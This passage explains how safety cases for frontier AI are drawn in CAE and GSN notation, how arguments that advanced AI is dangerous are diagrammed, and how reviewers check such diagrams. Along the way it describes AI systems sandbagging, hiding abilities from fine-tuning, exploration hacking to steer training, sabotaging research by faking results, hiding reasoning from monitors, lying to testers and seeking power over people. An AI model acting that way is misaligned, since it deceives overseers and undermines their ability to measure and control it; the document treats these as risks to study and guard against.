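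Barrett and colleagues put figures on both in a hypothetical expansion of the branch, which they used to try out ways of calculating confidence. One claim is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI offline takes at most 7 days. Another is that an AI-enabled novel attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over 7 days. Here is the support for the first, in simplified wording, with *x*, *y* and *z* for the time limits:

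```
   ( C2.2.1  It takes at most 7 days to detect a new )
   (         type of attack and take the AI offline. )
                           |
   / A2.2.1  Decomposition into /----( W2.2.1  The activities follow )
   /         three activities   /    (         each other without    )
                           |         (         delay.                )
         +-----------------+-----------------+
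         |                 |                 |
( C2.2.1.1      ) ( C2.2.1.2      ) ( C2.2.1.3      )
( Detection     ) ( Revising the  ) ( Taking the AI )
( takes at most ) ( safety case   ) ( offline takes )
( x days.       ) ( takes at most ) ( at most       )
(               ) ( y days.       ) ( z days.       )

|
                                    / Evidence      /----( W2.2.1.3  The test )
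                                    / incorporation /    ( was representative )

|           ( of real conditions.)
                                    [ E2.2.1.3 Successful test  ]
                                    [ of the emergency protocol ]
```

The side-claim W2.2.1 is meant to make the decomposition deductive. Barrett and colleagues want every deductive step to use only two rules of logic, joining separate claims with "and", and inferring *q* from *p* together with "if *p*, then *q*". W2.2.1 therefore has to be the "if–then" premise, but it isn't worded as one. The author also needs to add that *x* + *y* + *z* is no more than 7. Suppose the limits are 4, 2 and 1 days. The activities finish within 7 days if each starts the moment the previous one ends, but if staff wait two days for a manager to approve the shutdown, they can take 9.

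Barrett and colleagues add a defeater lower in the diagram. Some evidence suggests that staff won't follow the emergency protocol under pressure, which is a reason to doubt W2.2.1.3. The test succeeded, but the rehearsal didn't expose the company to the large losses that a shutdown may cause in a real emergency.

The $1 billion claim rests on a substitution, in which past attacks stand in for AI-enabled ones. No past attack of a new type caused losses above $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection, so the inference is that an AI-enabled one won't cause that much harm in 7 days. The side-claim points to a theory, kept outside the main argument, of why the past is a good guide here. But the historical figure counts from detection, while the 7 days in C2.2.1 include the time that detection takes, so the historical figure leaves out harm done before anyone noticed the attack. Taking the AI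 offline also doesn't disable malicious software that attackers have already made with it. Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument, and they point out that it covers only financial harm.

### The same fragment in GSN

```
+--------------------------------------------------+
| N0  It takes at most 7 days to detect a new type |--> Context: what counts
|     of attack and take the AI offline.           |    as a new type
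+--------------------------------------------------+
                          |
                          v
/ StrN  Argument over the three activities         /--> Assumption: no delay
/       in the response                            /    between activities
        |                 |                 |
        v                 v                 v
+---------------+ +---------------+ +---------------+
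| N1  Detection | | N2  Revising  | | N3  Taking    |
| takes at most | | the safety    | | the AI offline|
| x days.       | | case takes at | | takes at most |
|               | | most y days.  | | z days.       |
+---------------+ +---------------+ +---------------+
       <>                <>                 |

v
                                ( Successful test of     )
                                ( the emergency protocol )
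```

GSN and CAE differ most in how they treat W2.2.1. GSN has no side-claims, so the author has to turn it into an assumption or a fourth goal. If it becomes an assumption, readers have to take on trust the statement they have most reason to question. A fourth goal can have evidence, but it looks like another activity instead of the reason the three activities are enough. The side-claim under E2.2.1.3 has the same problem. CAE keeps each side-claim next to the step that depends on it.

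GSN is better than CAE at showing which claims lack support and what the terms mean. The diamonds under N1 and N2 show that nobody has supported those claims yet. In the CAE version, a reader can't tell whether the support is missing or on another page. GSN also has a place in the diagram to define "a new type of attack", which Goemans and colleagues define in a table at the end of their paper.

They chose CAE because its symbols are simpler for readers who know neither notation, though they report no experiment on this. CAE is better for an argument like theirs, where most of the doubt is about whether a set of tests or a list of dangers is enough. GSN suits a large safety case that several teams maintain, because it has modules, contexts and marks for unfinished branches. An author who must use GSN can keep most of the benefit of CAE by writing each strategy's side-claim as a goal.

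### Eight ways the template could fail

Goemans and colleagues attach eight defeaters to the template and suggest replies to six of them:

| | Reason for doubt | Suggested reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D2.1 | A novel attack could do harm before monitoring catches it, especially through copies of an open model. | none |
| D2.2 | The developer has strong incentives not to shut the system down. | none |
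| D3.1 | Governments may keep attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. | work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| D5.1 | Evaluators may pick tasks that the system does badly on. | outside validation of the tasks |
| D5.2 | Abilities may combine in ways that the total scores don't reflect. | outside validation of the tasks |
| D8.1 | People who find better ways to get results from a model may not publish them. | cautious thresholds |
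| D8.2 | Fine-tuning may miss an ability because the training examples weren't good enough. | cautious thresholds |
| D8.3 | After a sudden jump in ability, a scheming system might be able to hide what it can do even from fine-tuning. | monitor how ability grows with model size |

All eight are undercutting defeaters in Pollock's sense. They give reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but no reason to think that the system does help attackers. More tests of the same kind wouldn't answer them.

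Cautious thresholds answer D8.1 and D8.2 because they leave room for a model to be somewhat better than its test scores, but fewer models pass. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a system's scores approach the threshold, since small errors in the tests then matter more. The institute expects more capable systems to need other arguments.

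Some developers have reached that point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* attributes the incident to misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions. A developer can hardly argue that such a system is incapable of a serious attack. Sandbagging has also become a more pressing worry. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but OpenAI now advises developers to track whether their models recognise when they are in a test.

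### A case for a system that could do harm

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, mostly at the AI Security Institute, sketched a safety argument for a system capable of serious harm. Their hypothetical system is slightly better than people at AI research, and an AI company uses it internally. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

The company trains the system through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still recognise the better argument, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The safety case mainly concerns a version called prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks its answer into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

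The main claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. It rests on four others:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing how it plays.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
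4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Supporting claim 1 requires ruling out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might, for example, never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then settle into a different stable state from the one the argument requires. The paper suggests several ways to detect this, such as training a second model to predict the reward that untried strategies would earn, but says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

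Nobody can check directly whether the system's answers to hard research questions are true, so for Claim 2 the authors compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure, *M*. *M* would go through every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge each line of debate. Running it would take far too much computation. The authors argue that real debates would reach nearly the same answers as *M*, and that *M*'s answers would mostly be true.

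Each half has its own problems. A debater might win with a flawed argument so complicated that neither side has the computing power to find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent this, but the authors leave open whether it does. As for *M*, human judges may share biases, and someone who sees only one small part of a debate can't notice that a word's meaning has changed since an earlier part. *M*'s answers also have to stay the same when its inputs change slightly. The authors don't know how to support this claim, so its evidence box is blank.

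Claim 3 relies on the company continuing to train the system by debate while using it. For claim 4, the authors design the setting so that single mistakes matter little. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. If the system takes 10,000 actions in that time and ε is 1 in 1,000, it makes at most about 10 bad ones on average, so the company has to show that serious sabotage would take many more than 10. The authors can't say which mistakes the judges will miss, so they treat each one as if the system had chosen it to do the most damage.

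They also give a more general bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of steps before retraining and *T* the total number of steps. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is at most of the order of

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per step, which is ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the system runs longer, but the second stays the same because retraining can't correct mistakes that the debate rewards. Once ε′ is as low as the developer can get it, the only way to reduce the second term is to make each decision less harmful. The argument therefore doesn't apply to systems that could cause a disaster with a few actions. According to the paper, claims 3 and 4 both fail for such systems.

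They judge the whole argument "not strong with current techniques" and say that developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on arguments of this kind. This looks right, since a chain of four necessary claims can't be stronger than its weakest one, and claim 1 depends on a guarantee that doesn't exist yet. The diagram is more useful as a list of unsolved problems. They say it became the basis of the alignment part of the institute's research agenda.

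### What developers publish

Both papers print their whole argument as a diagram, but both are about hypothetical systems. For real systems, developers publish system cards, which describe a model and report its test results, and risk reports, which explain what danger the developer thinks remains and why it is acceptable. A system card can contain much of the evidence that the cyber template requires without stating the claims that connect a test score to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. The AI Security Institute observes that anyone who uses such scores to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, and the template only makes that argument explicit.

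According to Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, Google DeepMind had committed by 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases.

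Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for the decision to release a model. OpenAI's guidelines, as the Indian Express notes, cover only reinforcement learning, not release or internal use. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training") that the safety case must cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

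The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters, and the pause rule means the company has to keep the safety case true after approving it. Bu mentions no diagram or notation in describing the guidelines. Bu says that internal oversight bodies and auditors will have access to the safety cases, but the promise to publish applies to the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Outsiders may therefore learn more about how OpenAI reviews its safety cases than about what the cases argue.

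By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to each next stage. The post explains this approach in prose. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It gives more weight to the model's alignment as the model gains wider access. On 30 November, the company proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

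OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covertly working against the developers' intentions: that training gave the models no incentive for it, that tough tests don't bring it out, that the models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

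Listing the claims makes them look like four separate reasons for confidence. In CAE, the fourth would be better drawn as a side-claim for the second and third. If the models could hide their reasoning, they might also hide an attempt at subversion, so a clean record in tests and internal use would be weak evidence that they had made none.

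## Drawing the case that advanced AI is dangerous

GSN and CAE come with rules that fix what an arrow means. People who draw the argument that advanced AI is dangerous have no shared rulebook, and an arrow from X to Y in their diagrams can mean any of four things:

| Kind of diagram | What an arrow from X to Y means |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis map | believing X is a reason to be more confident of Y |
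| Causal diagram | X can bring about Y |
| Chain of premises | X is one of several statements that together prove Y |
| Probability network | the probability of Y depends on whether X is true |

The four are easy to confuse because they often, but not always, run the same way. For example, fire causes smoke, so a causal arrow runs from fire to smoke, but someone who sees smoke and infers a fire is reasoning in the opposite direction.

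Here is a sentence about AI risk that can be drawn in all four ways:

> Competition will push a company into releasing an AI system with goals nobody intended, and the system will take control from people.

### Maps of hypotheses

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, mapped the questions that divide researchers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseer intends. One question is whether unified, goal-directed agents would have a worthwhile advantage over other kinds of AI system. An arrow leads from it to the question of whether the first human-level AI will be such an agent. The arrow means only that the more a reader believes in the advantage, the more they should expect such an agent, other things being equal. Cottier and Shah describe their arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications".

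You can label an arrow "yes", "no" or "defer". "Defer" is for people who think a question isn't ready to be answered. Some researchers, for example, think the idea of an agent is too vague to say whether the first human-level AI will be one.

The sentence about competition looks like this as a hypothesis map:

```
+-----------------+  yes  +-----------------+  yes  +-----------------+
| Will companies  | ----> | Will one release| ----> | Will AI take    |
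| compete hard?   |       | a system with   |       | control from    |
|                 |       | unintended      |       | people?         |
|                 |       | goals?          |       |                 |
+-----------------+       +-----------------+       +-----------------+
```

A reader who becomes more confident in one "yes" should become more confident in the next, but the map doesn't show by how much. Someone could be certain that companies will compete hard and still think there is only a 1% chance that AI will take control.

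Some arrows on Cottier and Shah's map lead to approaches instead of questions, and each gives a reason to take that approach. For example, if today's machine learning methods can scale up to human-level AI, that is a reason to do safety research on those methods. People can agree that the methods can scale and still not take this approach, because they may think that aligning AI will take deep new insights into intelligence either way.

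Missing arrows are hard to interpret too. One reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted, when the explanation seemed to fit a different box. The person who replied, months after the diagram was made, was no longer certain of the original reason. The connection the reader suggested was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean that a weak link was left out to avoid clutter.

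Cottier and Shah also left out premises that AI safety researchers mostly accepted, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. An outsider who rejects the thesis won't find a box for it in their diagram.

### Causal diagrams

Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, drew a diagram of how a new technology could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the basic version, researchers develop dangerous knowledge, it spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers.

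Aird then added shortcuts. Military scientists could release a pathogen they had developed themselves, so the knowledge wouldn't need to spread. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory, nobody would have to use it deliberately either. A physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable would cause extinction without a collapse first. People who overlook the shortcuts may rely on the wrong protection. Stricter rules on publishing research don't prevent laboratory accidents, and seed banks help only if people survive to plant the seeds.

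Green arrows connect possible interventions to the steps they target. An intervention either makes a step less likely or changes how it happens, so that the next step becomes less likely. Here is the sentence in this style, with dotted arrows for the interventions:

```
+-----------------+       +-----------------+       +-----------------+
| Companies       | ----> | One releases a  | ----> | The system      |
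| compete hard.   |       | system with     |       | takes control   |
|                 |       | unintended      |       | from people.    |
|                 |       | goals.          |       |                 |
+-----------------+       +-----------------+       +-----------------+
                                   ^                         ^
                                   :                         :
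                          ( Outside tests   )       ( A way to shut   )
                          ( before release  )       ( systems down    )
```

This version is the most useful for deciding where to act. It gives no reason to expect any of the events, because an arrow means only that one event can lead to the next. It also needs a shorter path for a system that takes control while the company is still testing it, since outside tests before release might come too late to prevent that.

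Aird didn't design the diagrams to cover feedback loops, slow catastrophes or numerical estimates. The first two matter for AI. A small accident could make companies more careful, which would change the chance of every later step. Cottier and Shah include a route on which small problems build up as people come to depend on AI, and that route may have no single harmful event to put in a box.

### Chains of premises

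Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the danger as six premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In simplified wording, the claim is that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.
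2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for instance causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
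6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. To judge premise 5, a reader has to assume that AI systems have already sought power on the scale described in premise 4. The claim that today's chatbots are harmless is therefore not an objection to premise 5, though it might be one to an earlier premise. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for all of them together, while warning about the pitfalls of putting numbers on a multi-step argument. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

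Premises 3 and 6 are not events, so the six premises should not be read as six events in a causal diagram. Premise 6 is a judgement about what matters, so no safety measure could prevent it. Premise 3 compares two levels of difficulty. Premise 4 could be true even if premise 3 were false, because one careless company might skip an easy safety step. Carlsmith presents his argument as one of several versions of the worry about AI.

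Small changes of wording also matter in a chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table and notes that the two sets aren't identical. One of its claims is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. A laboratory experiment could support that claim but give little support to premise 4, which requires enormous effects in the real world.

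As a chain of premises, the sentence about competition becomes:

```
              +---------------------------------------+
              | C  AI will take control from people.  |
              +---------------------------------------+
                                  ^
          +-----------------------+-----------------------+
          |                       |                       |
+-------------------+   +-------------------+   +-------------------+
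| P1  Companies     |   | P2  If they do,   |   | P3  If one does,  |
|     will compete  |   |     one will      |   |     that system   |
|     hard.         |   |     release a     |   |     will take     |
|                   |   |     system with   |   |     control from  |
|                   |   |     unintended    |   |     people.       |
|                   |   |     goals.        |   |                   |
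+-------------------+   +-------------------+   +-------------------+
```

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept C, so a sceptic must reject at least one of them. Only this version of the four requires that. However, it can't represent the view of someone who half believes P2, and it leaves out every other way in which AI might take control.

### Probability networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box has a table of probabilities. The arrows can't form a loop. A box with no arrows leading into it has a single probability of being true, and any other box has one for each combination of the boxes that point to it. The standard example has three boxes:

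```
( Rain ) ---------> ( Sprinkler runs )
     \                   /
      v                 v
       ( Grass is wet )
```

Suppose it rains on 20% of days. The sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days and 40% of dry days, and the grass is wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and dry otherwise. In 1,000 days, it rains on 200 and the sprinkler runs on 320 of the dry days, so the grass is wet on 520. Someone who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 200/520, or about 38%. If they then see the sprinkler running, they should lower it to below 1%, because the sprinkler ran on 322 days and only 2 of those were rainy. The arrows in the diagram run from cause to effect, but learning that something happened can change the probability of its causes as well as its effects.

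The sentence about competition needs three boxes in a row and some numbers, which are invented here:

| Box | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Companies compete hard | 80% |
| One releases a system with unintended goals | 50% if they compete hard, 10% if they don't |
| AI takes control from people | 20% if there is such a release, 1% if there isn't |

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 420 contain such a release and about 90 end with AI in control. Of those 90, 80 follow the whole route in the original sentence. The chain of premises leaves out the others, in which a company makes the mistake without much competition or AI takes control in some other way.

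The network has no arrow from competition straight to the loss of control. Unlike a gap on Cottier and Shah's map, this commits the author to a definite claim that, once we know whether a release happened, competition makes no further difference to the probability of losing control. That claim is probably false, since a company in a close race might also be slower to shut its system down. The author should add the arrow, which would raise the number of probabilities for the last box from two to four.

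The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to turn Cottier and Shah's map into a larger model that can hold probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the resulting model, which is based on a literature review and discussions with experts. It covers how people might build human-level AI, how fast its abilities might then grow, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control. Users can enter experts' estimates or their own in the software. An arrow from one box to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

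The team had to give up some of the original map's flexibility. A table of probabilities has no natural entry for "defer", so a researcher who thinks "agent" is too vague has to give a number anyway. Building such a model by hand is also slow. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates that it takes weeks, and tries to cut this to minutes by having a language model read the text and produce the network.

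Meyer's system first extracts the structure and then the probabilities, so a person can check the boxes and arrows before any numbers go in. His design chapter, *AMTAIR*, works through a short passage stating that human-level AI will probably lead to an intelligence explosion, that this could produce systems that seek power, and that "without solved alignment" such systems threaten humanity. The system turns this passage into a chain of four boxes, from human-level AI to existential risk.

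In the passage, the danger depends on a condition about alignment, but the chain has no box for it. A reader who thinks researchers will solve alignment would accept the passage but reject the network, and the network would not show why.

Turning words into numbers is even harder. In Meyer's version of the sprinkler example, the system turns "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains into a probability of about 1%, but many people would use "usually don't" for something that happens one time in ten. The same text can also produce different structures or numbers on different runs.

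Two people made their own networks by hand from Carlsmith's report and another paper, and Meyer found that the structures were similar but the probabilities varied. This is mildly encouraging about structure, but Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. For now, the system seems better suited to producing a first draft than to replacing a careful reader.

### Mistakes that come from mixing arrows

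On a hypothesis map, doubt about one piece of evidence can weaken the case for AI risk without defeating it. According to Cottier and Shah, early arguments relied heavily on the idea that AI abilities would jump suddenly. A reader who doubts the jump might conclude that there is no danger, but the map includes other routes to disaster. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes treat a sudden jump as essential to the argument, and he disagrees.

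Another mistake is to treat evidence as a cause. Suppose an AI system lies to its testers, and they take this as a sign that it has goals nobody intended. On a hypothesis map, an arrow runs from the lying to the goals. If the company reads that arrow as causal, it might train the system to stop lying and believe that it has removed the danger. But if the goals caused the lying, the company has removed only the sign of the problem.

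Probability networks lead to a similar mistake about policy. A person who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that it probably isn't raining, but they can't stop the rain by switching the sprinkler on. Similarly, a company that chooses to publish a safety case may be safer than most, because careful companies are more likely to publish one, but forcing a careless company to publish wouldn't necessarily make it as safe. Predicting what a policy would do requires arrows that stand for causes. MTAIR's arrows don't always stand for causes, which limits what anyone can infer from the model about policies.

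Authors can prevent much of this by stating what their arrows mean. Cottier and Shah put a box in the corner of their map to explain the arrows, and wrote reasons beside many of the labels. Aird used colour to distinguish interventions from causes.

### Drawing an objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to the step from the danger argument's premises to its conclusion. They reconstructed the argument as having two main premises, that superintelligent AI is coming and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argued that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, but in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has.

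*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping the debate, shows this objection in the Argument Interchange Format, a standard for storing arguments on a computer. The format gives each inference step a node of its own, so an objector can attack the step directly. In simplified form:

```
( Superintelligent AI     )   ( Any level of intelligence )
( is coming.              )   ( can go with any goal.     )
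             |                             |
             +--------------+---------------+
                            v
                    < inference step > <- - - - ( "Intelligence" changes )
                            |                   ( meaning between them.  )
                            v
              ( AI is an existential risk. )
```

This is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense, so AI could still be an existential risk even if the objection succeeds. A defender could reply that the second premise is true of both kinds of intelligence. That reply would attack the objection and leave the original boxes unchanged.

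The objection might not apply to every version of the argument. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which relies on a single AI system becoming all-powerful. The mapmaker judged the two versions to be essentially the same and gave their inference steps the same identifier, so software that combines the diagrams will apply the objection to both. This is fair to Bostrom only if the mapmaker's judgement is right, and the finished diagram doesn't show that judgement.

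*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* also includes an attempt to use software to determine which side of a dispute is winning. The dispute is over the philosopher David Chalmers's premise that AI somewhat more intelligent than people would lead to AI far more intelligent than people. The software looks for sets of claims that someone could accept together while answering every attack on them. Given the premise and several objections to it, the software finds two sets, one for each side. When the mapmaker adds Chalmers's replies to the objections, only the set containing his premise remains. Adding a counter-reply reverses the result, and when each side attacks the other's latest point, there are two sets again.

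The software counts every unanswered attack as successful, however weak, so the result depends on who replied last. This makes it useful for finding unanswered objections but a poor way to decide who is right.

A more basic problem with using GSN for two-sided debates is that each argument has one main goal, and every other box has to support, explain or challenge something already in the diagram. This suits a safety case, where the company has to defend one claim. In a debate about AI risk, it would make one side the author and the other the critic, even though the critics may have their own claim to defend.

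Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct one such claim as the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as increasing hype and investment and letting technology executives dominate policy discussions. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk is a distraction. Someone could accept this and still believe that AI might kill everyone, so the argument doesn't challenge "AI is dangerous" and needs its own diagram.

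The first premise also contains the causal claim that the talk caused the investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk. A small causal diagram would show this disagreement better than another premise box.

For the whole debate, it seems better to put a question at the top, as Cottier and Shah do, or to draw a separate diagram for each side, so that neither side has to present its case as a list of objections to the other's.

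### The objection from artificial structure

People who make these diagrams hope to improve discussion. Cottier and Shah wanted researchers to find out what they disagree about, the MTAIR team hoped for better debates, and Carlsmith said that he cared more about productive debate than about his particular number. There is some reason to share this hope, because critics can dispute numbered steps much more easily than a general feeling that AI is dangerous. For example, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the argument in steps, starting with the claim that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and then lists the gaps she sees in it.

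The main objection is that a neat diagram can misrepresent why people believe its conclusion. Chalmers asked for a standard argument that AI will lead to ruin, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supplied one in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), but wrote that people's real reason is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". The observations that mattered most vary from person to person, and people may struggle to say what they were.

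His argument has five premises. The first three describe what will happen by default: AI systems that can do science as well as people will want to kill everyone if they don't value human survival, they won't value it, and early ones will be powerful enough to succeed. The fourth is that these defaults make human extinction very likely if a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first. The fifth is that such a breakthrough is very unlikely.

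Bensinger says the last premise is much stronger than he needs, because a breakthrough might happen and still not be enough. If a critic persuades him that a breakthrough is likely, the argument as written fails, but he has little reason to feel safer. The critic may then think Bensinger is stubborn, while Bensinger thinks the critic has refuted a premise he never relied on.

The structure also forced him to make some arbitrary choices, because many of his supporting arguments bear on several premises and he had to choose where to list each one. He wrote a good deal about AI systems having goals in the premises, mainly because he was writing for Chalmers's readers. He doesn't discuss goals in those terms in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, where he lists ten reasons without arranging them as premises. A diagram of the five premises would present a clear argument but wouldn't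 show very accurately what convinced him.

Bensinger replies that even an artificial argument helps organise a discussion, because people can say which premise they want to examine. That seems right, as long as nobody expects him to change his mind as soon as one premise fails.

Another reply is that the objection mainly concerns chains of premises. A hypothesis map can show thirty weak considerations that each make the conclusion a little more likely, and a Bayesian network can also show which of them depend on each other. Thirty considerations that all come from one assumption support the conclusion far less than thirty independent ones, and the person who holds them may never have checked whether they are independent. But a diagram with thirty weak arrows is hard to read, and its author still has to remember what the considerations were.

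An author who prefers the simpler chain can answer much of the objection in a few lines beside it, by listing what persuaded them and estimating, for each premise, how much less confident they would be if it were false.

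## Reviewing a single diagram for gaps and faults

The person who drew a diagram knows what they meant, so they can easily overlook a missing step. A reviewer has to work out what the argument is before they can criticise it. According to SCSC, this often turns into "industrial archaeology", with reviewers searching for the claims and evidence. They may then write several rounds of comments about presentation before anyone examines the reasoning.

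SCSC recommends a review in four stages, which it takes from a 2007 workshop paper by Tim Kelly.

### The four stages

The reviewer first identifies the main claim and the strategies, assumptions, context and evidence that go with it, a step called argument comprehension. GSN makes this quick because each element has its own symbol, but the reviewer must still check that the author used the symbols properly. A typical fault is a strategy box that contains a hidden claim. Some diagrams have the right shapes and arrows but no real argument, and the reviewer can return those without further review.

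The reviewer next checks whether the diagram's structure is well-formed, looking for circular arguments, claims with no support, evidence with no clear purpose, and fragments that connect to nothing. Some of these are normal in a draft, so a loose fragment may be a fault only once the author says the argument is finished.

To check expressive sufficiency, the reviewer asks whether the author has written down enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. The reviewer looks for omissions, such as an undefined term or a group of goals with no explanation of why they support the goal above them, and judges the quality of the explanations later.

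That question belongs to the last stage, criticism and defeat, where the reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion and looks for reasons to doubt them. For diagram A, this stage requires some knowledge of hacking, though most of the earlier work doesn't.

The stages run from easiest to hardest, and each one depends on the work before it. A reviewer can't look for circular arguments until they know which boxes support which. An unclear argument can look like a weak one. If diagram A had no glossary, an expert might spend days showing that the model helps computer science students, only to learn that the team doesn't count them as novices. SCSC advises stopping whenever a problem at one stage is likely to cause trouble later, to avoid wasting expert reviewers' time.

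A team that follows the order too strictly could spend weeks tidying a diagram whose main evidence is worthless. Early reviews reduce this risk. SCSC recommends several reviews during a project, ideally with the people who will eventually have to accept the argument. They usually won't approve a half-finished argument, but they can say whether they see any serious flaws in it.

### Six ways in which support can fall short

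For the last stage, SCSC lists six attributes that affect whether the premises are enough. The problems in the right-hand column are invented.

| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | A problem that diagram A could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Does the support deal with the whole claim? | The task list (C3) leaves out phishing emails. |
| Dependency | Are items that look separate really independent? | The outside experts (E2) used the company's own scoring script, so one bug could spoil both E1 and E2. |
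| Definition | Is the argument too narrow or too broad? | "Material help" covers only attacks that a novice couldn't otherwise finish, so cutting an attack from a month to a day doesn't count. |
| Directness | Does the support address the claim itself? | G0 is about what novices can do with the model, but the team tested the model without any novices. |
| Relevance | Does the evidence bear on this claim? | The team ran the automated tests on version 2.0, and G0 is about version 2.1. |
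| Robustness | Would the claim survive a small change in the evidence? | The model failed several tasks only at the last step. |

A reviewer's comments are more useful when they name the attribute, as in "lack of coverage" rather than "insufficient argument", because the author then knows where to start.

Robustness depends on how pessimistic the assessment is as well as on the margin. A wide margin is normally better than a narrow one, but SCSC points out that a narrow pass on a pessimistic assessment may be more persuasive than a wide pass on an optimistic one. For example, a model that only just fails a test when experts give it hints is probably less capable than one that fails by the same margin working alone.

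The attributes overlap. Tests on an old version, for example, could count as a problem of relevance or of coverage, and it doesn't much matter which the reviewer chooses. The attributes also don't add up to a score, since an argument can do well on five and fail because of the sixth. Calculating a numerical confidence requires other methods.

### Diagram A under review

Suppose the company hires an outside reviewer for diagram A. The reviewer needs only a few minutes to understand it. G0 is the main claim, Str1 describes the argument without claiming anything, and the assumption and the definitions are in the right kinds of box. The structure is also sound, because every goal has something under it, both branches end in evidence, and no arrow leads back to an earlier box.

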